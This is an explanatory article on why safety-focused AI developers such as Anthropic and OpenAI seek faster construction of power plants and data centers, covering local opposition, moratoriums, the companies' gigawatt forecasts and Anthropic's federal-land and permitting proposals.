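# Safety-focused AI companies' support for rapid energy and data center expansion

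## The companies, their power needs and the people who oppose data centers

Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers of artificial intelligence (AI) warn that their systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They also ask the United States government to help them get more power plants, transmission lines and data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computer chips on which AI runs, built faster. Computing power is one of the main things that make AI more capable, so these companies are in effect asking for help in speeding up a technology they describe as dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors.

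The companies see no contradiction in this. They usually argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful developers had better be among the leaders. Anthropic adds the idea of a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier pulls its rivals toward safer practice. This reasoning is less persuasive outside the industry. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, Silver (2026) interviewed the journalist Jasmine Sun, who had heard people in San Francisco argue that a 50 percent chance of curing every disease justifies a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Sun doubted that most Americans would take that bet and pointed out that nobody is offering them the choice.

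### Which developers count as safety-focused

A safety-focused company is an AI developer that was founded on, or publicly claims, a special commitment to preventing harm from advanced AI. The label is not an endorsement of that claim. Amazon and Meta build data centers on a comparable scale but do not present themselves this way.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-focused AI company. Former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI's claim to be safety-focused rests mostly on its 2018 charter. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people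 at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did.

The label "safety-focused" fits Google DeepMind less clearly. Its head, Demis Hassabis, joined Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in signing a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But DeepMind is part of Google, which also needs data centers for search, video and cloud customers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has the strongest claim to the label on paper, since it announced at the start that safe superintelligence would be its only product.

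Critics dispute the label "safety-focused" for different reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. Others hold that no company racing to build the most capable models deserves the label, whatever precautions it takes.

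### Power, computing and what has to be built

A watt measures power, the rate at which something uses or produces energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour. Running constantly for a year, it would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, as much as some 800,000 American homes. Households pay mostly for energy, by the kilowatt-hour, but the grid must have enough plants and wires to meet peak demand, which is measured as power. This is why developers state their needs in gigawatts and why, as VandeHei (2026) explains in *The data center era that's reshaping America*, people generally give the size of a data center in megawatts.

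The chips in a data center do two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model for users. A training run that drew one gigawatt for a hundred days would use 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours and then end, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. Training can happen far from users, but inference, as Sun told Silver, benefits somewhat from being near them because people want quick answers.

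Computing power matters to capability because a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training computation grows, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported in 2020. The error is roughly proportional to the computation raised to the power of minus 0.05, so ten times the computation cuts it by about 11 percent. Each further cut of that size requires another tenfold increase, which explains much of the industry's demand for electricity. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given level of ability requires, but developers have mostly used the savings to build stronger models. Training and running models have also become harder to separate, since current models give better answers when they use more computation on a question, and much of their training now consists of running them on practice problems. Including its share of cooling and networking,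 a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation draws between one and two kilowatts, so a gigawatt can run between half a million and a million of them.

To use that gigawatt a developer needs three things, and different authorities approve each.

A data center needs local permission to use the land. Many counties once allowed data centers "by right" in certain zones, so a project that met the written rules could go ahead. According to Tech Policy Press, counties including Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia now require a special permit with site assessments, noise studies and a public hearing. The building usually needs state environmental permits too, for its backup generators or its water. It also needs interconnection, which is the approval and physical work required to connect a large customer to the grid. In May 2026, data center requests for nearly 12 GW were waiting in the New York grid operator's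 queue, according to Linklaters.

The power plant needs its own interconnection, plus an air permit if it burns gas or a federal license if it is nuclear. Some developers avoid part of the wait by generating power at the data center itself. These on-site plants can be very big. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) describes an Amazon-backed plant in Pecos County, Texas, with permits for up to 7.65 GW.

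A transmission line generally needs a certificate from regulators in every state it crosses, as well as rights to the land along its route. If a line or a plant touches federal land, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) also requires a federal environmental review.

The companies address most of their requests to the federal government, which can change the rules for its own land, nuclear licensing and parts of the grid but has little direct say over county zoning. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, stresses in its guide *Bans and Moratoriums* how much authority local governments have over data center approvals. Opponents have been most successful at the local level.

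### Data center opposition in late 2026

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed an AI data center in their area (48 percent strongly), and only 7 percent were strongly in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant nearby. Majorities in every party opposed data centers, though Democrats (56 percent) were more often strongly opposed than Republicans (39 percent). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition, but it rose steeply, from 49 percent in a survey ending in March to 61 percent in June and July. The two March results differ by 22 points, so neither should be relied on alone. Gallup asked specifically about data centers for AI, which may explain part of the difference.

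In April Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, in their own words. In order of frequency, they gave:

1. Use of resources, which half of opponents mentioned. Water and energy came up equally often, at 18 percent each.
2. Local quality of life (about one in five), such as traffic, population growth and better uses for the land.
3. Cost (a similar share), including higher utility bills and public money spent on construction.
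4. Pollution, including noise (16 percent).
5. Worries about AI itself, which made up most of the remainder.

The order of people's objections to data centers depends on how they are asked. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, which Fortune (2026) reported, rising energy bills came first at 67 percent. The complaint that the gains from AI will go to corporations followed at 59 percent, and about half were concerned about the local environment. Energy bills are probably a reason that people readily agree with but less often mention unprompted.

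Fear of AI did not rank near the top in either survey, and Sun's reporting in Wisconsin and Michigan is consistent with that. She heard little about the technology unless she raised it. People were angry that their own officials had signed secrecy agreements with developers and, as they saw it, sold them out. Sun thought the worry about water was overblown but the strain on the grid was serious. Her findings come from a reporting trip of about ten days, not a representative sample, but they fit the polls and add an anger at officials that did not appear in either poll, as reported.

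#### Local bans and pauses

Nobody keeps an official register of local restrictions, and the counts differ widely. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) gives the lowest, a National League of Cities tally of at least 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium (a temporary legal ban on new data centers) or a permanent ban. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, found that 270 jurisdictions had adopted a moratorium between January and early September and 25 more had extended one. Her employer, GatherGov, which sells records of local meetings to developers, used one of Anthropic's models to sort them. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher count, which combines moratoriums and bans. Stan cites two counts above 500, but these include places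 that merely restrict data centers. A fair estimate for autumn 2026 is between 300 and 500 local pauses and bans.

Local restrictions on data centers vary in strength. Commerce, California, paused applications for 45 days. In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, in the same state, approved a permanent ban that only another public vote can undo. Some pauses ended early. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million. Others ended as planned, once the new rules were ready.

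It is less clear how much construction this opposition has stopped. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a project-by-project audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of about 21 GW planned in areas with a moratorium, SemiAnalysis judged only 2.3 GW likely to be delayed, against 38 GW due to come online in 2027. Most moratoriums did not affect a project's site, permit or timeline. However, the audit left out a statewide pause in Texas, and a moratorium is only one way to stop a project. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter of 2026 at $64 billion. Projects also fail for lack of money or a grid connection, so that sum does not measure what opponents achieved. Still, a fight over a particular site seems to threaten a developer more than a general ban does.

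#### States and Congress

New York went furthest among the states. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers of 50 MW or more while officials study their effects (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*). Her office described a freeze of up to a year, but according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the order contains no such limit. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for one project with strong local support. In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott told agencies to halt approvals until they had audited demand for power and water.

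According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill on June 24. The bill would stop construction of data centers above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, and of facilities for developing or running AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that the bill has gained little support, largely because members of both parties fear falling behind China. Unlike nearly all the local measures, the bill restricts data centers in order to protect against the dangers of AI.

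#### The November midterms

On November 3, 2026, voters voted on 41 local data center measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found one exception to the industry's run of defeats, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia in which 46 of the 47 measures decided that year favored tighter control. Measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting about a data center, so this count overstates national opposition. The margins were still wide, with several Ohio bans passing by 70 percent or more.

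The effect on candidates is harder to isolate. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Georgia, Democrats took control of the commission that regulates utilities, and the incoming governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, lists these results with evident sympathy for the opponents, but concedes that statewide races rarely depend on one issue and that voters were concerned about the cost of living. She also reports that a political fund on the other side, Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on races around the country with little success. Within a week of the vote, Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centers, although no one had applied to build one there.

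Safety advocates are a separate and much smaller group of researchers, nonprofit organizations and campaigners outside the companies who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Some of them want to slow the building of stronger models, and data center opponents could make that building harder because they have votes and local power that advocates have never had. But most opponents object to bills, water and noise. A developer could settle those complaints, or move to another county or country, and go on training the same models. Advocates therefore disagree about whether to seek an alliance with data center opponents.

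## How Anthropic and OpenAI arrive at their power figures

Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that American AI will need a total of 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028, including capacity that was already running. OpenAI's figure, from October 2025, is a target: it wants the country to add 100 GW of generating capacity every year for all uses. Outsiders can check only Anthropic's figure step by step, because Anthropic showed most of its working and OpenAI showed none.

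### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

The calculation in Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) starts from the power it takes to train one model:

1. A single training run at the frontier will need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW data center in 2028. This is Anthropic's own projection. It also cites others in the industry who expected 5 GW at some point between 2028 and 2030.
2. "A handful" of American companies will each want a run of that size. Anthropic does not give the number, but its total of 20 to 25 GW for training implies four or five.
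3. Inference will use about as much power as training, or more, which adds at least another 20 to 25 GW.
4. The sum is 40 to 50 GW, and higher if inference outgrows training.

"At least 50" GW is therefore the top of the range unless demand for inference outpaces demand for training. The total scales with the power assumed for a single frontier training run. If a run in 2028 needed 3 GW, the same method would give a total of 24 to 30 GW. Anthropic bases its projection partly on internal research that it has not published.

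Four months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected one model's training run to need about 5 GW by 2027, spread over several linked clusters of computers. It had also recommended a national target of 50 GW of additional power for AI by the same year. In July, Anthropic lowered its figure for the 2027 run to 2 GW and moved the date for the total to 2028, but kept the total at 50 GW. With July's inputs, the need in 2027 comes to only 16 to 20 GW. Anthropic also changed what the total measured, from power that the country should add to power that it should have in operation.

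A government might reasonably aim for more than the expected need, since power projects often run late. But the total did not change when its main input changed a lot, which suggests that Anthropic did not derive it strictly from the steps above. The July document first takes the 50 GW from outside forecasts, then gives the calculation by company.

### The outside forecasts behind the estimate

Anthropic relied on three forecasts for 2028, which count different things. RAND, a policy research organization, extrapolated the growth in AI chip production to get a worldwide total. SemiAnalysis's *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) covers only computing equipment, not cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, counted American data centers of every kind. The last column below converts each figure to the power that AI in the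 United States would need, including cooling.

| Forecast | What it counts | Figure for 2028 | Rough total for US AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | AI worldwide | 117 GW | 53 GW at a 45% US share; 88 GW at 75% |
| SemiAnalysis | US AI equipment without cooling | 56 GW | 67 to 84 GW |
| Berkeley Lab | All US data centers | 74 to 132 GW | 44 to 79 GW if AI uses 60% |
| Anthropic's own steps | US training and inference | 40 to 50 GW or more | 40 to 50 GW or more |

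The conversions depend on a few assumptions. Anthropic used the American share of all data center power, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) put at almost half. The American share of AI power is probably higher, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that the United States owned about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers. Epoch AI adds 20 to 50 percent to the power of the computing equipment for cooling and other overhead. The 60 percent in the Berkeley Lab row is only an illustration, because Anthropic says only that AI accounts for most of the laboratory's total.

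On this common basis, 50 GW is near the bottom of the range, so Anthropic's figure was not extreme by the standards of mid-2025. The forecasts are not fully independent, though. RAND extrapolated from chip production, and Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes the Berkeley Lab model as sensitive to chip shipments, so a chip shortage would make both forecasts inaccurate.

Outside estimates also give little support to the 5 GW training run. According to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, RAND expected training to demand up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest runs drew a little over 100 MW and that their power had grown by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, the largest runs would need just over 1 GW in 2028 and about 5 GW in 2030. Anthropic's projection was roughly two years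 ahead of this trend.

Epoch AI considers it typical for data centers to draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. At 80 percent, 50 GW of data centers would use 350 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) a year. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* gives the government's forecast of American demand in 2027 as 4,379 TWh, so AI would take about 8 percent. Its share of generation would be nearly the same, because the United States trades little electricity with its neighbors. At 60 percent of capacity, the data centers would use 263 TWh, or 6 percent of demand.

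Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centers of all kinds will use 10 percent of American electricity generation in 2030, or 14 percent if they grow faster. At 80 percent load, Anthropic's figure would probably put total data center use above the 10 percent projection, because it doesn't include ordinary data centers.

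### OpenAI's 100 gigawatts a year

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the company's request in a letter to the White House science office. Lehane (2025) wrote that 100 GW a year would cover AI, ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of retiring plants, but did not say how much was for AI.

By Lehane's count, the United States added 51 GW in 2024, so the target of 100 GW a year would roughly double the pace of building. Five years at that rate would add 500 GW to a national fleet that OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts at 1,251 GW. Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI runs with partners, had committed to 10 GW in total at the time. BloombergNEF forecasts in *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) that total American data center capacity will reach 118 GW in 2030. Data centers alone therefore cannot justify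 100 GW a year unless much of the new capacity runs only part of the time. This is possible, since 100 GW of solar panels in a sunny region produce perhaps 25 GW on average.

OpenAI's main argument for the target is the "electron gap", its name for China's lead in adding power capacity. To close it, OpenAI asked for public money as well as quicker permits. Between the September paper and the October letter, its requests included:

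- **Tax credits.** Congress would extend a credit for semiconductor factories to grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers themselves.
- **Loans and guarantees.** The government would help manufacturers expand and would guarantee loans so that AI companies could buy American-made chips.
- **Priority for scarce equipment.** The Defense Production Act, which lets the government move chosen orders to the front of the line, would cover gas turbines and transformers for AI projects. A national reserve would hold copper, aluminum and rare earths.
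- **Grid connections.** Federal rules would standardize how large customers connect, with faster treatment for those that agree to cut their use when the grid is strained.
- **Environmental review.** Agencies would shorten reviews under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and NEPA.
- **Training for workers.** Lehane estimated that OpenAI's own plans would require 20 percent of the country's existing workforce in trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics over five years.

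OpenAI's permit and grid requests overlap heavily with Anthropic's. Cutting power use at peak times deserves more attention than its place in the list suggests, because it would reduce the need for new plants. Most of the system has spare capacity outside the few hours of highest demand. Ostrovsky (2026) reports an estimate in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centers could free 76 GW of existing capacity if they cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 percent, with the cuts made during those hours. He adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Lehane wrote that OpenAI designs its data centers to reduce their use at peak times.

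Google, DeepMind's parent, answered the same White House request for comments in early 2025 as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Just Security. Google's needs go well beyond DeepMind's, so anything it asks for is poor evidence of what DeepMind requires. Anthropic's method would not suit Safe Superintelligence, which under its announced plan would need little power for inference before it reaches superintelligence.

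### The comparison with China

Both companies compare how much generating capacity the United States and China add. Anthropic wrote that China brought more than 400 GW online in 2024, about ten times the American total excluding storage. OpenAI put the additions at 429 GW for China and 51 GW for the United States. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also gave the American addition as 12 percent, right after a statement about global growth. That is 12 percent of China's addition. If 51 GW were 12 percent of the world's addition, the world total would be smaller than China's alone.

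These are figures for rated capacity, the most that a plant can produce. A solar panel reaches its rating only in strong sunlight, whereas a data center needs power all night. According to Delaware Valley Journal, wind and solar made up 83 percent of China's 429 GW, and coal and gas another 54 GW. To convert this to average output, assume that China's new wind and solar plants produce 17 percent of their rating over a year and that everything else produces 50 percent:

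- Wind and solar: 356 GW × 0.17 = 61 GW
- Coal and gas: 54 GW × 0.50 = 27 GW
- The remainder, mostly water and nuclear power: 19 GW × 0.50 = 10 GW

The total is just under 100 GW, less than a quarter of the headline figure. But most of what the United States added in 2024 was also solar, along with batteries, which generate no power. If the 51 GW produces 25 percent of its rating, the American addition is about 13 GW. The gap narrows from 378 GW to around 85 GW, but the ratio hardly changes, with China still adding seven or eight times as much. The objection that Chinese capacity is mostly wind and solar is correct, but it does not remove China's lead. It also does not apply to OpenAI's count of nuclear reactors under construction, 33 in China and none in the United States, because reactors run most of the time.

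It is much less clear that this lead measures anything about AI. China's new plants supply a whole industrial economy. David Fishman, who studies the country's power sector, told Fortune (2025) that China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's annual consumption. China has also had trouble turning electricity into computing. According to a Chinese analysis translated by ruima (2025), the United States lacks power, while China lacks the means to convert power into AI output. In Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, China held 15 percent of the computing power, a fifth of the American share. China could power a very large expansion of AI if it had the chips. Until it does, adding American power plants does not close a gap in AI, because the United States is ahead in computing.

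### Capacity running and under construction in late 2026

Anthropic's total now looks reachable. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power at once. Anthropic had cited a 2023 forecast of 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028, a level the industry passed about three years early.

The best evidence for late 2026 is Epoch AI's database of individual sites, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November, the 99 data centers it covered had 20.4 GW of capacity, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Scaling up by that share gives about 44 GW worldwide, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. If between half and three quarters of the 44 GW is in the United States, US AI capacity was roughly 22 to 33 GW at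 the end of 2026.

Reaching 50 GW from there by the end of 2028 requires growth of 23 to 51 percent a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent worldwide in 2025, according to IEA figures in Enlit World. At that pace, the United States would reach 50 GW roughly on time. But the IEA expects growth to slow. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that this consumption will triple by 2030, growing about 25 percent a year, and warns that supply chain bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. On that path, the country reaches 50 GW in 2028 only if it starts near the top of the range. If "by 2028" means the beginning of that year, when Anthropic wanted the training sites finished, the country will probably miss the target.

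SemiAnalysis forecast faster growth, with 21 GW of new American data center capacity in 2026 alone. If that pace continued for two more years and at least two-thirds of the new capacity were for AI, the United States would have 50 GW or more of AI capacity by the end of 2028.

The forecast of a 5 GW training run looks less accurate. In late November the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with 1.25 GW of computing equipment. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, had 1.04 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 1.53 GW for Colossus 2 in 2027, or about 2.1 GW with cooling, which matches Anthropic's figure for that year. But the largest site it lists for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, reaches only 2.26 GW, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the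 true value about 80 percent of the time, and an error of that size would still leave Fairwater short of 5 GW.

A bigger site could still appear. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and two more doublings from November 2026 would bring it to 5 GW in mid-2028. But Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has begun, and Anthropic expects a frontier data center to take 18 to 24 months to build, so a developer would have to break ground very soon. A developer could also link several sites for one training run, as Anthropic assumed in March 2025. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, although it expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

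The step from training to inference looks about right. OpenAI used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of the company's computing that year went to inference and the rest to research and training. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that Anthropic cited, had also expected a balanced split.

Anthropic's method wrongly assumes that a handful of frontier developers account for most of the demand. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents (a measure of computing power based on a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the worldwide total at about 16 million. More than 60 percent of AI computing power was therefore used by other organizations or for other work, such as running cloud customers'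 models. If the United States does reach 50 GW in 2028, training runs will probably be smaller, and other uses of AI computing much larger, than Anthropic expected.

### Sources of error and the companies' interests

Efficiency gains are the most obvious reason demand could fall short. The IEA finds that the energy an AI system uses per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and Epoch AI finds that AI hardware does about 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year. So far, wider use and larger models have more than offset these savings, but that may not continue. A fall in investment would also cut demand quickly, because developers have to buy chips years before they recover the cost.

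Forecasts of this kind have failed badly before. Around 2000, some analysts claimed that computers and the internet would soon use half of American electricity, and the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey helped show that they were wrong. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) again compares reports of "explosive" growth with the data. Its caution was reasonable, but the evidence since then has mostly favored the higher forecasts. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52 percent between December 2025 and July 2026, but the main reason was that developers had announced more projects, and they do not finish everything they announce.

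The figures could also be too low. Anthropic counts one large training run per company, but developers use several times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final runs. Some of that work can use the same machines at other times of the year, so it doesn't increase the power needed in proportion. AI agents are also likely to increase demand, because they work through long tasks and use far more energy than a chatbot giving a short answer. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue.

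Even an accurate forecast of demand would not show that the government has to act. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity limits American computing more than anything else does. Ostrovsky thinks that supply will probably keep up, because electricity costs little compared with chips and developers will pay for it. Musk's company brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028. On-site power avoids much of the delay that Anthropic and OpenAI complain about, but it causes more local air pollution.

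Both companies have reasons to prefer a high forecast. They rent nearly all of the hardware they use, so a surplus of data centers and power would lower their costs, while a shortage would hold back their models and revenue. Others would bear much of the loss from building too much. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) lists ratepayers among them, and also notes that forecasts that are too low raise the risk of blackouts. OpenAI has another interest because it asked for tax credits that would cover data centers like its own.

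This does not mean that Anthropic was dishonest about the 50 GW. The figure was lower than most of the forecasts Anthropic cited, and Anthropic knows more than outsiders do about how large its next models will be. The companies' interests are a better reason to doubt the figures supported only by their own statements, which are the 5 GW training run in 2028 and OpenAI's 100 GW a year. The companies can also partly make their forecasts come true, because they decide how large a model to train and how much capacity to rent.

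## What Anthropic's permitting and grid proposals would change

Most of *Build AI in America*, the July 2025 report in which Anthropic made its 50 GW estimate, lists steps the federal government could take to speed up construction. Anthropic proposes that the government lease federal land to developers, who could then avoid county zoning because federal agencies make most of the decisions there. It does not ask anyone to overrule county zoning on private land, where opponents have won most of their victories. Its other proposals would speed up environmental reviews, air permits, power lines and grid connections, and several of these would also help projects on private land.

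Anthropic writes that the executive branch could make these changes without new authority from Congress. That is roughly true of the main proposals, though a few, such as a full NEPA exemption for data centers on federal sites, would need a law. Acting without Congress is quicker, but it means that residents who lose a say in their county would not get one through their representatives in Washington.

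### Federal land in place of county zoning

A developer on private land needs the county's permission. Where a Virginia county requires a special exception, local officials may refuse it after a public hearing, as Compute Law Blog explains. A county can also close whole districts to data centers, as Prince William County has done with its agricultural land, according to AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*.

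Anthropic wants the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites to AI developers, mainly in the West. Developers would get power from nearby federal land managed by the Bureau of Land Management. Anthropic describes this as replacing zoning with National Environmental Policy Act review, which the federal government controls and can speed up. It calls state and local zoning one of the most common causes of failed energy projects. The survey it cites covered wind and solar developers, so it offers only indirect evidence about data centers.

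Residents would lose more from this proposal than from any of the others. The county would not hold a hearing, local officials could not vote to reject a project, and a ban like the one in Monterey Park would not apply. Anthropic asks the government to choose sites with clean air and no wetlands or endangered species, where a project would do little harm to communities. Federal officials would weigh these criteria, but the community would have no right to refuse a project.

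Anthropic's claim that federal land also protects projects from other state restrictions is too broad. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest, although it assumed that the state could not apply its land use plans there. State law applies much less on military bases where the federal government holds exclusive authority, so how much a state could still require of a data center would depend on the site.

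States would keep some control over electricity as well. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8 GW campus on the department's land at Paducah, Kentucky. The state's utility commission must still approve the agreement to supply the campus with power.

### Environmental review before anyone has chosen a site

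NEPA requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a decision and publish the results before making it. The agency can still approve a harmful project, as long as it has studied the harm. The most thorough kind of study often takes years. For types of decisions that normally have little effect, an agency can use a categorical exclusion and skip the detailed study.

Anthropic suggests several ways to go faster:

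- **Programmatic review.** An agency would study the general effects of AI data centers once, before choosing any site, and reuse the study for each project. Residents could comment on it, but at that stage they would not know that it concerned them.
- **Categorical exclusions.** Agencies would create more of these for parts of AI projects and borrow each other's. The Air Force already has one for projects similar to others that it found harmless in a similar setting. An exclusion usually comes with no comment period.
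- **National security exemptions.** New agency rules would allow faster reviews for projects such as large training sites. The existing exception covers only emergencies.
- **Old reviews.** Agencies would rely on past studies where they fit, such as a 2024 study of solar power on more than 30 million acres of western land.

A general study makes sense for effects that hardly vary between sites, such as the emissions of a standard generator. It is much less useful for noise, water and traffic, which vary by site and are among residents' most common complaints. Anthropic says an advance review could satisfy NEPA "partially or fully" for a given site. If agencies let it satisfy only part of the requirement, residents would still get a study of their own area.

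Anthropic rejects China's approach to permitting. It says that construction permits there typically take three to six months, partly because many officials skirt environmental reviews or do not enforce them, and that copying many of these practices would violate core American values. Its proposals keep the main American safeguard, people's ability to challenge an approval. That safeguard was already getting weaker, since the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025 that judges should defer to agencies on how much a NEPA review has to cover.

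A dispute in Nevada suggests that excluding the public can backfire. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on about 80 acres of public land near Boulder City. *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026) reports that there was no comment period or town hall meeting. Nada Culver, the bureau's former second-in-command, told Heatmap that consulting local governments first is central to the law that governs these lands. On September 1 an administrative judge put the project on hold because the original permit was for a solar plant, according to Outdoor Life's *First AI Data Center Approved on Federal Public Land*. The case did not test Anthropic's plan, which would have agencies change their procedures openly, but people can evidently still stop a project on federal land, at least temporarily, after the agency has approved it.

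### Air permits and backup generators

State agencies issue most of the Clean Air Act permits that large gas plants, and sometimes big groups of diesel generators, need before construction starts. They issue them on both federal and private land. The agencies check whether the plant would push local pollution above legal limits, and the public can comment.

For large training sites, Anthropic mostly accepts this process and asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to help states complete it faster. It also suggests exploring whether an exemption for federal contracts, loans and grants might apply to leased land. The legal argument looks weak, because the clause Anthropic cites lets the president exempt a contract from rules about federal dealings with polluters, which are separate from the rules on construction permits.

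The second part of the report, on smaller data centers around the country, goes further and would have the EPA let states write national security exemptions into their own air permit rules. Each state could decline, but in a state that agreed, residents could lose the review that estimates a plant's effect on their air before construction.

Anthropic also wants to let data centers run their backup generators more often. Under EPA rules, an engine with an emergency permit can run as long as an outage lasts, but only about 50 hours a year for most other purposes. A good argument for relaxing this limit is that a data center is easier to connect quickly if it can switch to its own generators on the few days a year when the grid is most strained. But running them more would make the air dirtier for neighbors. A 1 GW campus would need about 400 generators of 2.5 MW each, most of them probably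 diesel, and grids are often most strained on hot days, when smog also tends to be worst.

### Power lines without state approval

New power lines generally need approval from state utility commissions, and Anthropic blames this requirement for much of the delay in building them. It says new projects have taken an average of more than ten years to complete since 2005, and that only 55 miles of new high-voltage line were built in 2023, compared with 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.

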